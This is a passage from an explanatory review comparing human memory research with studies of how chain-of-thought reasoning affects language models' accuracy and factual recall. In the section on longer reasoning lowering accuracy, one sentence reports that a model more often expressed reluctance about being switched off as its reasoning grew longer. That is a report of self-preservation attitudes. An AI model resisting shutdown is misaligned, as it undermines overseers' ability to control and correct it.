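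More recent experiments suggest the opposite. Francisco-Andres reports that Xi, Gardner and Burke (2026) gave older adults either one or three attempts at a missing word, and that those given three had recovered more of the words a week later. In their second experiment, people who had an extra 30 seconds to search got stuck again less often than people who had to answer immediately.

Both sets of results could be right. Extra time gives people a chance to find the word, and finding it makes it easier to recall later, but if they fail, the extra time strengthens the wrong link. The overall effect would depend on how often people find the word. The comparisons also differ, since Xi and colleagues compared some extra time with none, while Warriner and Humphreys compared 30 seconds with 10. People may find most of the words they are going to find in the first few seconds, so that searching for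 longer mostly strengthens the wrong link.

The harm that Warriner and Humphreys found is also to the next attempt, two days later. It doesn't mean that people who search for 30 seconds do worse on the current question, since they can give the answer as soon as it comes to mind.

### Changing an answer in a test

Exams show what happens when people reconsider an answer. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) studied why most people believe they should stick with their first answer in a multiple-choice test, when nearly all the research has found that changes help. Coders looked for changed answers in the psychology exams of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois. A summary by NYU Stern gives the results for the 3,291 changes they found: 51% were from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.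 The net gain was about half a question per student. Kruger and colleagues think people believe in sticking with their first answer because changing a right answer to a wrong one causes more regret than failing to correct a wrong one.

These figures don't show that students should reconsider every answer, because the students chose which answers to change, presumably ones they doubted. If they had been made to revise answers at random, they would have risked changing more right answers to wrong ones. Psychology exams also test more than recall, and some corrections may have come from rereading a question or working something out. And a multiple-choice test, like a line-up, shows people the right answer among other options.

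Reconsidering an answer helps students mainly when they doubt it, so confidence is a useful guide to which answers to revisit. In *The instinct fallacy*, undergraduates recorded how confident they were in each answer while taking a real multiple-choice exam. These ratings accurately predicted their performance, but the beliefs they formed after the exam did not. One of the researchers explains in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* that students marked each answer as "known" or a "guess". On the questions they were least sure about, their first answers were wrong more than half the time, and most of their revisions were to the correct answer.

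### Slow answers and extra time

Comparing people's fast answers with their slow ones doesn't show what extra time does, because people tend to spend longer on harder questions. They can name a familiar capital immediately, and search their memory only when nothing comes to mind. Suppose someone answers 60 easy questions in two seconds each and gets 57 (95%) right, then spends 20 seconds on each of 40 hard questions and gets 16 (40%) right. If this person would have got only 10 of the hard questions right in two seconds each, the extra time added six right answers.

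People can also misjudge how well they know something when it comes to mind quickly. Francisco-Andres cites work by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz in which people were less likely to recall an answer later if they had first retrieved it quickly.

To measure the effect of time itself, researchers have to set how long people deliberate, as Warriner and Humphreys did. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also did this, in a task that partly tested memory because the 48 statements were no longer on the screen when the students deliberated. Half of the students had to deliberate for three minutes. The others could stop when they liked, and took 23 seconds on average. The students with three minutes picked the best option 59.4% of the time and the others 56.9%, which isn't a significant difference. Confidence didn't differ significantly either. The longer period may have changed little because the students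 didn't use it. Those who had to wait three minutes estimated that they had needed only 37 seconds to decide.

The harm from forcing people to describe the robber suggests that making people say or write more may be riskier than giving them more time. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue can reject "oblong" and stay silent, but a person who has to write something down may add details they don't remember.

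## Which human findings carry over to models, and how logic and knowledge tasks differ

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used human experiments to predict where reasoning would hurt language models. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found people do worse when they think in words, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. Most were ordinary 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which reasoned only when prompted with a line such as "Let's think step by step", so the same weights produced both sets of answers.

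| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six of seven lost 2 to 9 points |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five lost 2 to 14 points |
| Vehicles with exceptions (passes needed to learn them) | 2.9 | 12.5 | Both needed more than twice as many |
| Spotting a contradiction (three datasets) | 51–53% | 74–94% | From a 32-point gain to an 8-point loss |
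| Tilting cups of water | 38% | 40% | From a 1-point gain to an 8-point loss, none significant |
| Choosing an apartment (three difficulty levels) | 47–80% | 45–87% | Two gained 1 to 15 points, one collapsed |

### The three tasks with losses

In the grammar task, a model read 15 strings of letters, such as FDXDC and DGUMQR, generated by a hidden set of rules. It then had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half the new strings did and half had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. People can often sort such strings correctly without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they do worse when they try to find them. In one trace, GPT-4o went wrong while looking for the rules. It wrote that all 15 examples have seven letters, although nine are shorter, and then rejected a valid string because it has only six.

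Better reasoning methods barely helped GPT-4o. Generating five lines of reasoning and voting on the best one raised its score by two points. Telling it to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for this task, raised the score only to 68%.

The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On 440 of the grammar problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. The researchers used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning. The comparison within GPT-4o is better evidence. Its score on 440 problems fell 31.5 points, from 94.0% to 62.5%, when it used a chain of thought. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how stand-ins can mislead. Separately trained reasoning models did much worse than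 chat models on a conversational quality called "warm restraint", but switching reasoning on in 11 models caused no significant loss in any of them.

In the face task, a model saw a computer-generated portrait and had to find the same person among five pictures. All the people shared the same age group, hair, eye colour and other such features, so describing these couldn't single anyone out. The losses look like verbal overshadowing, but unlike the participants in the robbery experiments, the models didn't have to remember the face, because the portrait stayed in the prompt while they chose. The losses therefore probably arose while the models compared the pictures. This fits Chin and Schooler's idea that describing a face changes how people look at the line-up better than the idea that it damages their memory.

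In the vehicle task, a model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes. It guessed, received feedback and went through the list again, up to 15 times. A climate clue such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris" predicted the class for about 80% of the vehicles, and the licence plate identified each one. All the earlier feedback stayed in the prompt, so from the second pass the model only had to look up the plate. With direct answers, GPT-4o usually had every vehicle right by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it did better on the first pass but got stuck at about eight out of ten, as it would if it kept applying the climate rule to the exceptions. A firm instruction to match licence plates removed the loss.

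### When to expect a parallel

Liu and colleagues expect reasoning to hurt a model when it hurts people and when the limitation responsible applies to models too. Language is a poor medium for fine visual detail, and explaining things in words favours simple rules over exceptions. Both limitations plausibly affect anything that reasons in words. In the other three tasks, the researchers think people fail for reasons that don't apply to models:

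- People without training in logic get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. Models have read a great deal of formal logic.
- People judge how far a cup can tilt before it spills more accurately by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. A model has no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning doesn't displace anything.
- People choosing an apartment have to rely on a general impression of dozens of statements they saw briefly. A model has all the statements in its prompt and can add up the good and bad points.

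This account fits only some of the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro was presumably trained on as much logic as GPT-4o and had the best direct scores on the contradiction task, yet it lost about five points with reasoning on two of the three datasets. In the apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% at the hardest level because it often failed to give any answer after reasoning, a failure unrelated to memory. The human effect behind that task is also doubtful. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable advantage for people who were distracted instead of deliberating, so there may be no difference between people and models to explain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatches might also come from the changes they made to the tasks.

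They also tested whether psychology is better than chance at identifying tasks where chains of thought reduce performance. From 378 existing comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought, they drew 50 at random and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average loss as their own 50 comparisons. But those 50 come from only six tasks, and several models tend to fail on the same task, so they are worth far fewer than 50 independent observations. The test shows that chains of thought reduce performance unusually sharply on these six tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so on other tasks taken from psychology.

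Human findings sometimes mispredict how reasoning affects models. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually infers that not all of them do. Adults draw this inference less often under time pressure (though psychologists dispute the finding), so one might expect more reasoning to make models less literal. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied only the amount of reasoning in 40 open models, and more reasoning made 30 of them read "some" or "or" more literally. The effect also depended on the length of the trace. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B was 37 points more likely to infer "not all" with 128 tokens of reasoning, but 22 points less likely with 1,024. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal with reasoning. Neither reading is a mistake, so these results show changes in interpretation, not losses of accuracy.

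Models also have weaknesses that human experiments would not lead anyone to look for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with Liu's, describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. The same researchers report that models using a chain of thought choose between gambles almost perfectly rationally, unlike people.

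None of Liu and colleagues' six tasks tests recall of a stored fact. The strings, faces, plates and apartments are in the prompt, and the model can work out the cup and contradiction problems from what the prompt contains. The vehicle task comes closest, because the class that goes with a plate is as arbitrary as a birthday. Reasoning led GPT-4o to follow a plausible rule instead of using the class given for the plate. Reasoning could similarly interfere with a fact stored in a model's weights, leading it to name a famous prize winner when it would have named a more obscure one by answering directly. But reasoning might help more with a stored fact that is hard to retrieve than with a class that GPT-4o could read in the prompt.

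### Mathematics and knowledge in the models of 2024

The 378 comparisons come from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, in which Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked which kinds of task benefit from a chain of thought. They first searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else combined, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

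They then ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets:

| Kind of task | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in everyday language | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The 4.2-point gain on knowledge comes mostly from questions that involve calculation. Two of the four knowledge datasets, MMLU and MMLU Pro, contain exam questions from many subjects, including mathematics and physics. Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. These accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the remaining questions, the two methods had almost the same accuracy.

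To find out why mathematics benefits, they split the work into planning and execution. A model first turned a word problem into a short program, and then either stated the result at once, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps, and little came from having the plan. The interpreter usually did better than the model working step by step. This suggests that a chain of thought helps mainly by giving a model somewhere to keep intermediate results.

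These results are weaker evidence about recall than the word "knowledge" suggests. All four knowledge datasets are multiple-choice, unlike SimpleQA, so a model can eliminate options. Accuracy could also stay equal because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Sprague and colleagues tested prompts on models without reasoning training, so their results don't show what a model does after training has shaped its reasoning traces.

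### Whether the contrast holds for newer models

Later work also finds a contrast between mathematics and knowledge tasks, but a less sharp one. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the findings of OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark designed to show when reasoning is worth the extra computation. More reasoning generally improves performance on algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. On simple factual retrieval and general knowledge, it often helps little or not at all, and can make performance worse.

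*GIM* (2026) compared low and high reasoning settings, estimating each model's ability on a scale that accounts for question difficulty. On this scale, high reasoning raised scores by 0.67 to 0.81 on questions with labels such as puzzles, planning and temporal reasoning, and by 0.33 to 0.35 on geography, biology, chemistry and general science. No label with enough questions showed a loss on average. But the benchmark's tasks deliberately combine several abilities, so a geography question may also involve a calculation or a comparison. The result shows that reasoning helps with questions that include knowledge, but it is weaker evidence on whether reasoning helps with recall itself.

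"Knowledge" can also mean knowing a technique. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tested models on programming problems and called some of them knowledge-heavy because they depend on standard methods, such as the segment tree, a structure for answering queries about ranges of data. Reasoning greatly improved results on these problems, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rating on data structures by about 500 points. A programmer who remembers what a segment tree is still has to adapt it to the problem and can test it on a small example, which isn't possible with a fact like someone's birthday.

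Reasoning may be less useful for questions that reward quick judgement. *StyleBench* (2025) found that on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, large models scored about equally well with every style of reasoning, while small models did badly with all of them. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) compared two versions of a Qwen model on predictions about school exercises. The reasoning version was 3.4 points better at judging an abstract property of the questions but 7.7 points worse at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often. The paper's explanation is that guessing from surface similarity works better than deliberation here, which resembles the explanation for the human experiments. But the two versions were trained separately, so training may account for part of the difference.

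### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning models get worse as they reason longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and identified five kinds of failure.

Claude models were the most easily distracted by irrelevant details. One set of questions begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds a probability puzzle or a piece of Python code, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probability puzzles and to about 80% on those with code. Its reasoning traces contain attempts to use everything in the prompt.

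OpenAI's models mostly ignored these distractions but were misled by familiar wording. Some questions are worded like a famous paradox but ask something trivial. For example, one gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better on these questions when the researchers added distracting sentences, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

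In the third kind of failure, models abandoned a sensible first guess when predicting students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Showing the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely solved the problem, since the models could then compare each student with real cases.

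The fourth kind appeared in logic puzzles in which a model must use a list of clues to work out who lives where or does which job. Models lost track of the clues and kept testing new possibilities. The fifth concerns attitudes rather than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed reluctance about being switched off when it reasoned for longer.

The evidence that length caused these failures is uneven because Gema and colleagues varied it in two ways, which gave different results on the logic puzzles. In the controlled version, they told the model how many tokens to use and insisted that it use them all. In the natural version, they let it answer each question five times and ranked the attempts by length. On the puzzles, four models improved when asked for more reasoning and the other five showed no clear trend, but all nine did worse in their longer natural attempts.

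Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. But the mistakes could also have caused the longer reasoning, since a model that misreads a clue will write more as it tries to resolve the resulting contradictions. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences in question difficulty, but not this explanation. DeepSeek R1's sharpest decline, from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions with five distractions, appeared only when the model chose how long to reason. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing because its accuracy fell both when it chose and when it was given a reasoning budget, even if the prompt said it needn't use the whole budget.

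The three models that Gema and colleagues tested showed no such decline with longer reasoning on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant details, though their traces were under 1,000 tokens. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the same ranking method to other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer attempts were worse on two benchmarks and better on two, but they were worse on all of them when the prompt contained misleading material. This study has the same problem of cause and effect, but both studies suggest that long reasoning is most harmful when the prompt contains misleading material.

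A short factual question usually contains no distracting information. Any distraction would have to come from the model's own reasoning, for instance if its trace included similar names and the model then treated them as candidate answers.

### Why a derivation is easier to check than a memory

If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418, it can find the mistake without outside help by dividing 418 by 17, or by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 to get 408. The question contains everything needed for the check, and a second method is unlikely to produce the same wrong number. The model has no such second method for checking a prize winner's name. It can answer the question again, but it will tend to repeat or accept a wrong name because it is using the same weights that produced it.

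How much a check helps depends on how often it passes right answers compared with wrong ones. If it passes a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, passing multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*b*. For example, if an answer starts out equally likely to be right or wrong, *a* is 0.95, and recalculating passes only 5% of wrong answers, then an answer that passes is 95% likely to be right. If recalling the fact again from the same memory passes 80% of wrong answers, the figure is only 54%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hundred more lines of checking can help a lot in arithmetic and hardly at all in recall.

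A model can partly check some facts. It can reject a candidate for a 2010 award if it recalls that the person died in 1990, although this won't show which of the remaining candidates won. Related facts can also support an answer, as long as the model recalls them correctly and they don't just repeat the original mistake. Derivation and recall therefore differ in degree, and a half-remembered formula that the model can test on small numbers falls between them.

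Models seem to check their work even when checking can't achieve much. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the content of reasoning traces into categories such as remembering, applying and evaluating. Traces for mathematics consisted largely of applying methods. In a task about adjective order, models recalled the rules early and applied little afterwards. But evaluation increased towards the end in every kind of task. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also reports evidence that when models reflect on an answer during reasoning, they mostly confirm it.

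The most direct evidence that arithmetic benefits more from checking than factual recall does comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026). It tested Tulu, an open model, on questions the model could answer correctly both with and without reasoning, but added a hint such as "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. On arithmetic questions, reasoning cut the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer from 79% to 19% at one stage of its training, and from 90% to 1% at a later stage. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 88% to 63% and from 96% to 65%, so the model still usually adopted the wrong answer even though it knew the right one. This is what one would expect if the model could recalculate a sum but had little way to check a fact.

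The experiment is small, with 111 presentations of knowledge questions and 129 of arithmetic, and it measures resistance to a wrong suggestion rather than unaided recall. Reasoning also helped with both kinds of question. Weak checking can explain why reasoning helps less with facts, but not, by itself, why it would do harm. A check that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't help, but it does harm only if the model replaces rejected answers with worse ones. Reasoning lowers accuracy only when it overturns more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. GPT-4o did this in the grammar task, when it invented a rule about length and rejected a valid string for breaking it.

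## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model

The best evidence that reasoning helps recall comes from asking one model the same closed-book questions with and without a reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. They kept only four of the 24 question templates in EntityQuestions, all with answers that are clear and hard to guess: who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and whom a person married.

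### Right answers over many attempts

Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate for that question is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no right one. For a question that a model gets right in 2 of 100 attempts, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 shows how many answers the model can produce at all.

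Reasoning raised pass@*k* in all three models and on both sets of questions, from a single attempt up to 100. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, researchers have usually found that a model with reasoning training beats its base model when *k* is small but not when it is large, which suggests that the training mostly made answers the base model could already reach more likely. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that for facts, reasoning unlocks answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. With 100 attempts, "unreachable" means rarer than about 1 in 100, because a model that gives an answer 1% of the time would still miss it in 37% of such tests.

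A large *k* also rewards varied guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. On a mathematics test with only 30 possible answers, a real model without reasoning training solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. To avoid inflating scores this way, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits *k* to 32.

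Reasoning could raise pass@100 through lucky guesses, because a model makes many random choices while writing a trace and only a few while writing a direct answer. Lucky guesses are unlikely on the four EntityQuestions templates, but SimpleQA Verified also asks for years and numbers, which are easier to guess. Qwen3-32B's sampling settings also differed between modes. It sampled only from the most likely tokens making up 80% of the probability when reasoning was off, and 95% when it was on, so the lower cutoff may have excluded some correct but unlikely direct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes.

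The gain in pass@1 is better evidence of improved recall, because more variety wouldn't normally make a single attempt more accurate. Pass@1 is also closer to what a user experiences. Ma and Hewitt (2026) independently found a gain in pass@1 at Columbia University, using other models and easier questions, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and MATH contains competition math problems.

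| | TriviaQA, off / on | Natural Questions, off / on | MATH, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% / 60.1% | 24.6% / 30.7% | 25.9% / 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% / 55.1% | 23.1% / 28.0% | 71.6% / 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% / 12.7% | 6.8% / 7.4% | 65.5% / 64.9% |

Short traces were enough; those of gpt-oss-20b averaged 94 tokens. With reasoning already on, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on the two recall sets by another 0.8 points on average.

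To switch reasoning off, Ma and Hewitt forced each model to begin with an empty reasoning trace. The mathematics scores suggest that this didn't always work. The smallest model did as well on competition problems without a trace as with one, which is hard to explain unless it wrote its working in the visible answer. If it also did this with trivia, the comparison would understate the benefit of reasoning. For the larger models, the comparison may overstate the benefit, since they normally reason before every answer.

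### Filler in place of a trace

A reasoning trace could help a model recall facts because of what it contains, or because writing it gives the model more computation. Each token takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the extra computation helps by replacing each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think", repeated to match the original trace's length.

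On SimpleQA Verified, single-attempt accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with meaningless filler text. Real reasoning traces averaged 27.9% on 975 of the same 1,000 questions, so the filler produced most of the single-attempt gain.

One question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, even though its reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a search the model couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 when given repeated filler, but not when given a single short piece of filler. This case is only an illustration, because a model that gives neighbouring years similar probabilities may switch between them by chance.

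Some of the 5.6-point gain from filler could also come from ON/OFF bias, because the filler tests ran in reasoning mode. Comparing filler of different lengths avoids this problem. The benefit fluctuated with length but peaked near 2,048 tokens, so extra computation seems to help only up to a point. Averaged over all values of *k*, real traces scored well above filler of any length.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that putting filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer also helps models without reasoning training, which have no reasoning mode to favour. When asked for one fact plus a sum, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 was right 54% of the time without filler and about 72% of the time with 100 to 500 pieces of it. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped about 10 points less, and very long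 filler lost some of the benefit. When the question required adding two recalled facts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

All of these questions involve addition, so the filler may have helped with the arithmetic rather than with recall. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* cites earlier findings that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, but reports that Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems.

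### Lists of related facts

The content of a trace also matters. When Gekhman and colleagues read traces for simple questions, they found that the models mostly wrote down related facts. Psychologists describe a similar process in people, called spreading activation, in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call the version in models factual priming, and tested it in four steps:

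1. A language model extracted every complete factual statement from a trace, leaving out plans and remarks about the question.
2. It removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. It removed statements that gave away the answer, whether the right answer or the one the model had chosen.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with the remaining list, either in place of its trace or in the prompt with reasoning off.

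The lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. They helped with reasoning on or off, and did considerably better than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with a list worked as well as the full trace and used far less text.

With reasoning off, for example, the model said the tenth King of Nepal was Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the statement about the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it filler instead, it answered with the seventh king.

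This question suits a list unusually well because a model that has written down nine kings only has to continue the sequence, whereas someone's birthday isn't part of any such sequence. The lists could also contain the answer, because the third step removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question. A statement that mentioned Birendra in another context could remain. When the researchers instead removed every statement that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less but still did considerably better than filler, so such hints explain only part of the benefit.

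### False facts inside a trace

A model that writes its own list of related facts can get some of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from the reasoning traces. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

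Harder questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least 10 hallucinated and 10 clean traces, leaving out those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They then plotted each question's success rate in hallucinated traces against its rate in clean ones. They expected a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

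Sampling noise alone can produce slopes like these. Suppose false facts make no difference, and each question has a single true chance *p* of a right answer. The rate measured from *m* clean traces will still miss *p* by a random amount, and random errors on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. The expected slope of an ordinary regression line is

Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

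If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(*p*) is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6, so the slope is *m*/(*m* + 2). The slope is then 0.83 with 10 clean traces per question, 0.91 with 20 and 0.96 with 50. Noise could explain the whole result if most questions had close to the minimum of 10 clean traces, but only a small part of it if most had 50.

Comparing averages avoids this problem, because random errors in both directions cancel out. Another experiment in the same paper allows this comparison. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if it kept only certain traces for each question.

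| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Removing traces with false facts raised accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. This understates the difference between clean traces and traces with false facts, because the comparison group includes both. If half the traces that stated facts contained a false one, the difference would be about twice as large, or two to three points. If a quarter did, it would be four to six points. Both estimates are rough, but they are far below the 15- and 39-point gaps in the pooled figures. Most of those gaps probably come from differences between questions.

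The remaining difference could exist even if false facts don't cause wrong answers. Traces with more statements are more likely to contain a false one. If 5% of statements are false, 14% of traces with three statements will contain at least one, compared with 64% of traces with 20. The model may also write more when it is struggling. Inserting false facts into randomly chosen traces would be a better test.

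The checking could have distorted the comparison too. The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so true but obscure facts may have counted as false. They confirmed the checker's verdicts by hand, but on only 20 facts.

### Telling stored facts from recallable ones

Filler and related facts can help a model find an answer only if the model has stored the answer or enough related information to work it out. Calderon and colleagues therefore tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

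To test storage, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. Both tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. In two they asked for the bassist, and in the other two, called reversed questions, they gave Paterson's name and asked for the band.

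Calderon and colleagues tested recall with reasoning off and on. A model answered each item eight times and passed it if more than half of the graded answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of the two passage tasks with reasoning off, and as recallable if the model passed all four questions.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, confirmed that small models can store a fact without being able to recall it. They controlled the training, so they knew which facts each model had been trained on. In the main experiment, they taught two copies of a model the same invented capitals, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". The first copy had already been trained on other capitals in five formats, including questions and answers, and the second only on plain statements. Both could complete the original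 sentence for nearly every capital. When given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was new to both, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second was never right, even when trained four times as long.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference in any of their 104 tests. Large models have seen questions in many forms, so they have probably already had the kind of practice that Jang and colleagues gave to only one copy. These models still have trouble when a question reverses the direction of a fact.

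The two criteria exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, however, because a model needs to pass only one task to count as storing a fact but four to count as recalling it. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each item, with or without the passage, would appear to store 96% of facts and recall 41%. Real results aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller. GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 83% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%.

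### Results for 13 models

The GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 models were not trained to reason before answering, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to write a chain of thought. The first four columns below are percentages of all facts. The last column takes only the stored facts that the model did not recall directly and shows the percentage it recalled with reasoning.

| | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but never recalled | Share recovered |
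|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
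| GPT-4.1 mini (prompted) | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted) | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B (prompted) | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 4B (prompted) | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 1B (prompted) | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4% |

GPT-5 and the best Gemini models stored 95–98% of the facts. In the seven models with reasoning training, reasoning recovered roughly 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This would be expected if reasoning mostly helps models find stored answers, though facts they haven't stored may also be harder in other ways.

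Making a model larger seems to help it store facts more than it helps it recall them. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, but even with a chain of thought, the largest failed to recall about 41% of the facts it had stored.

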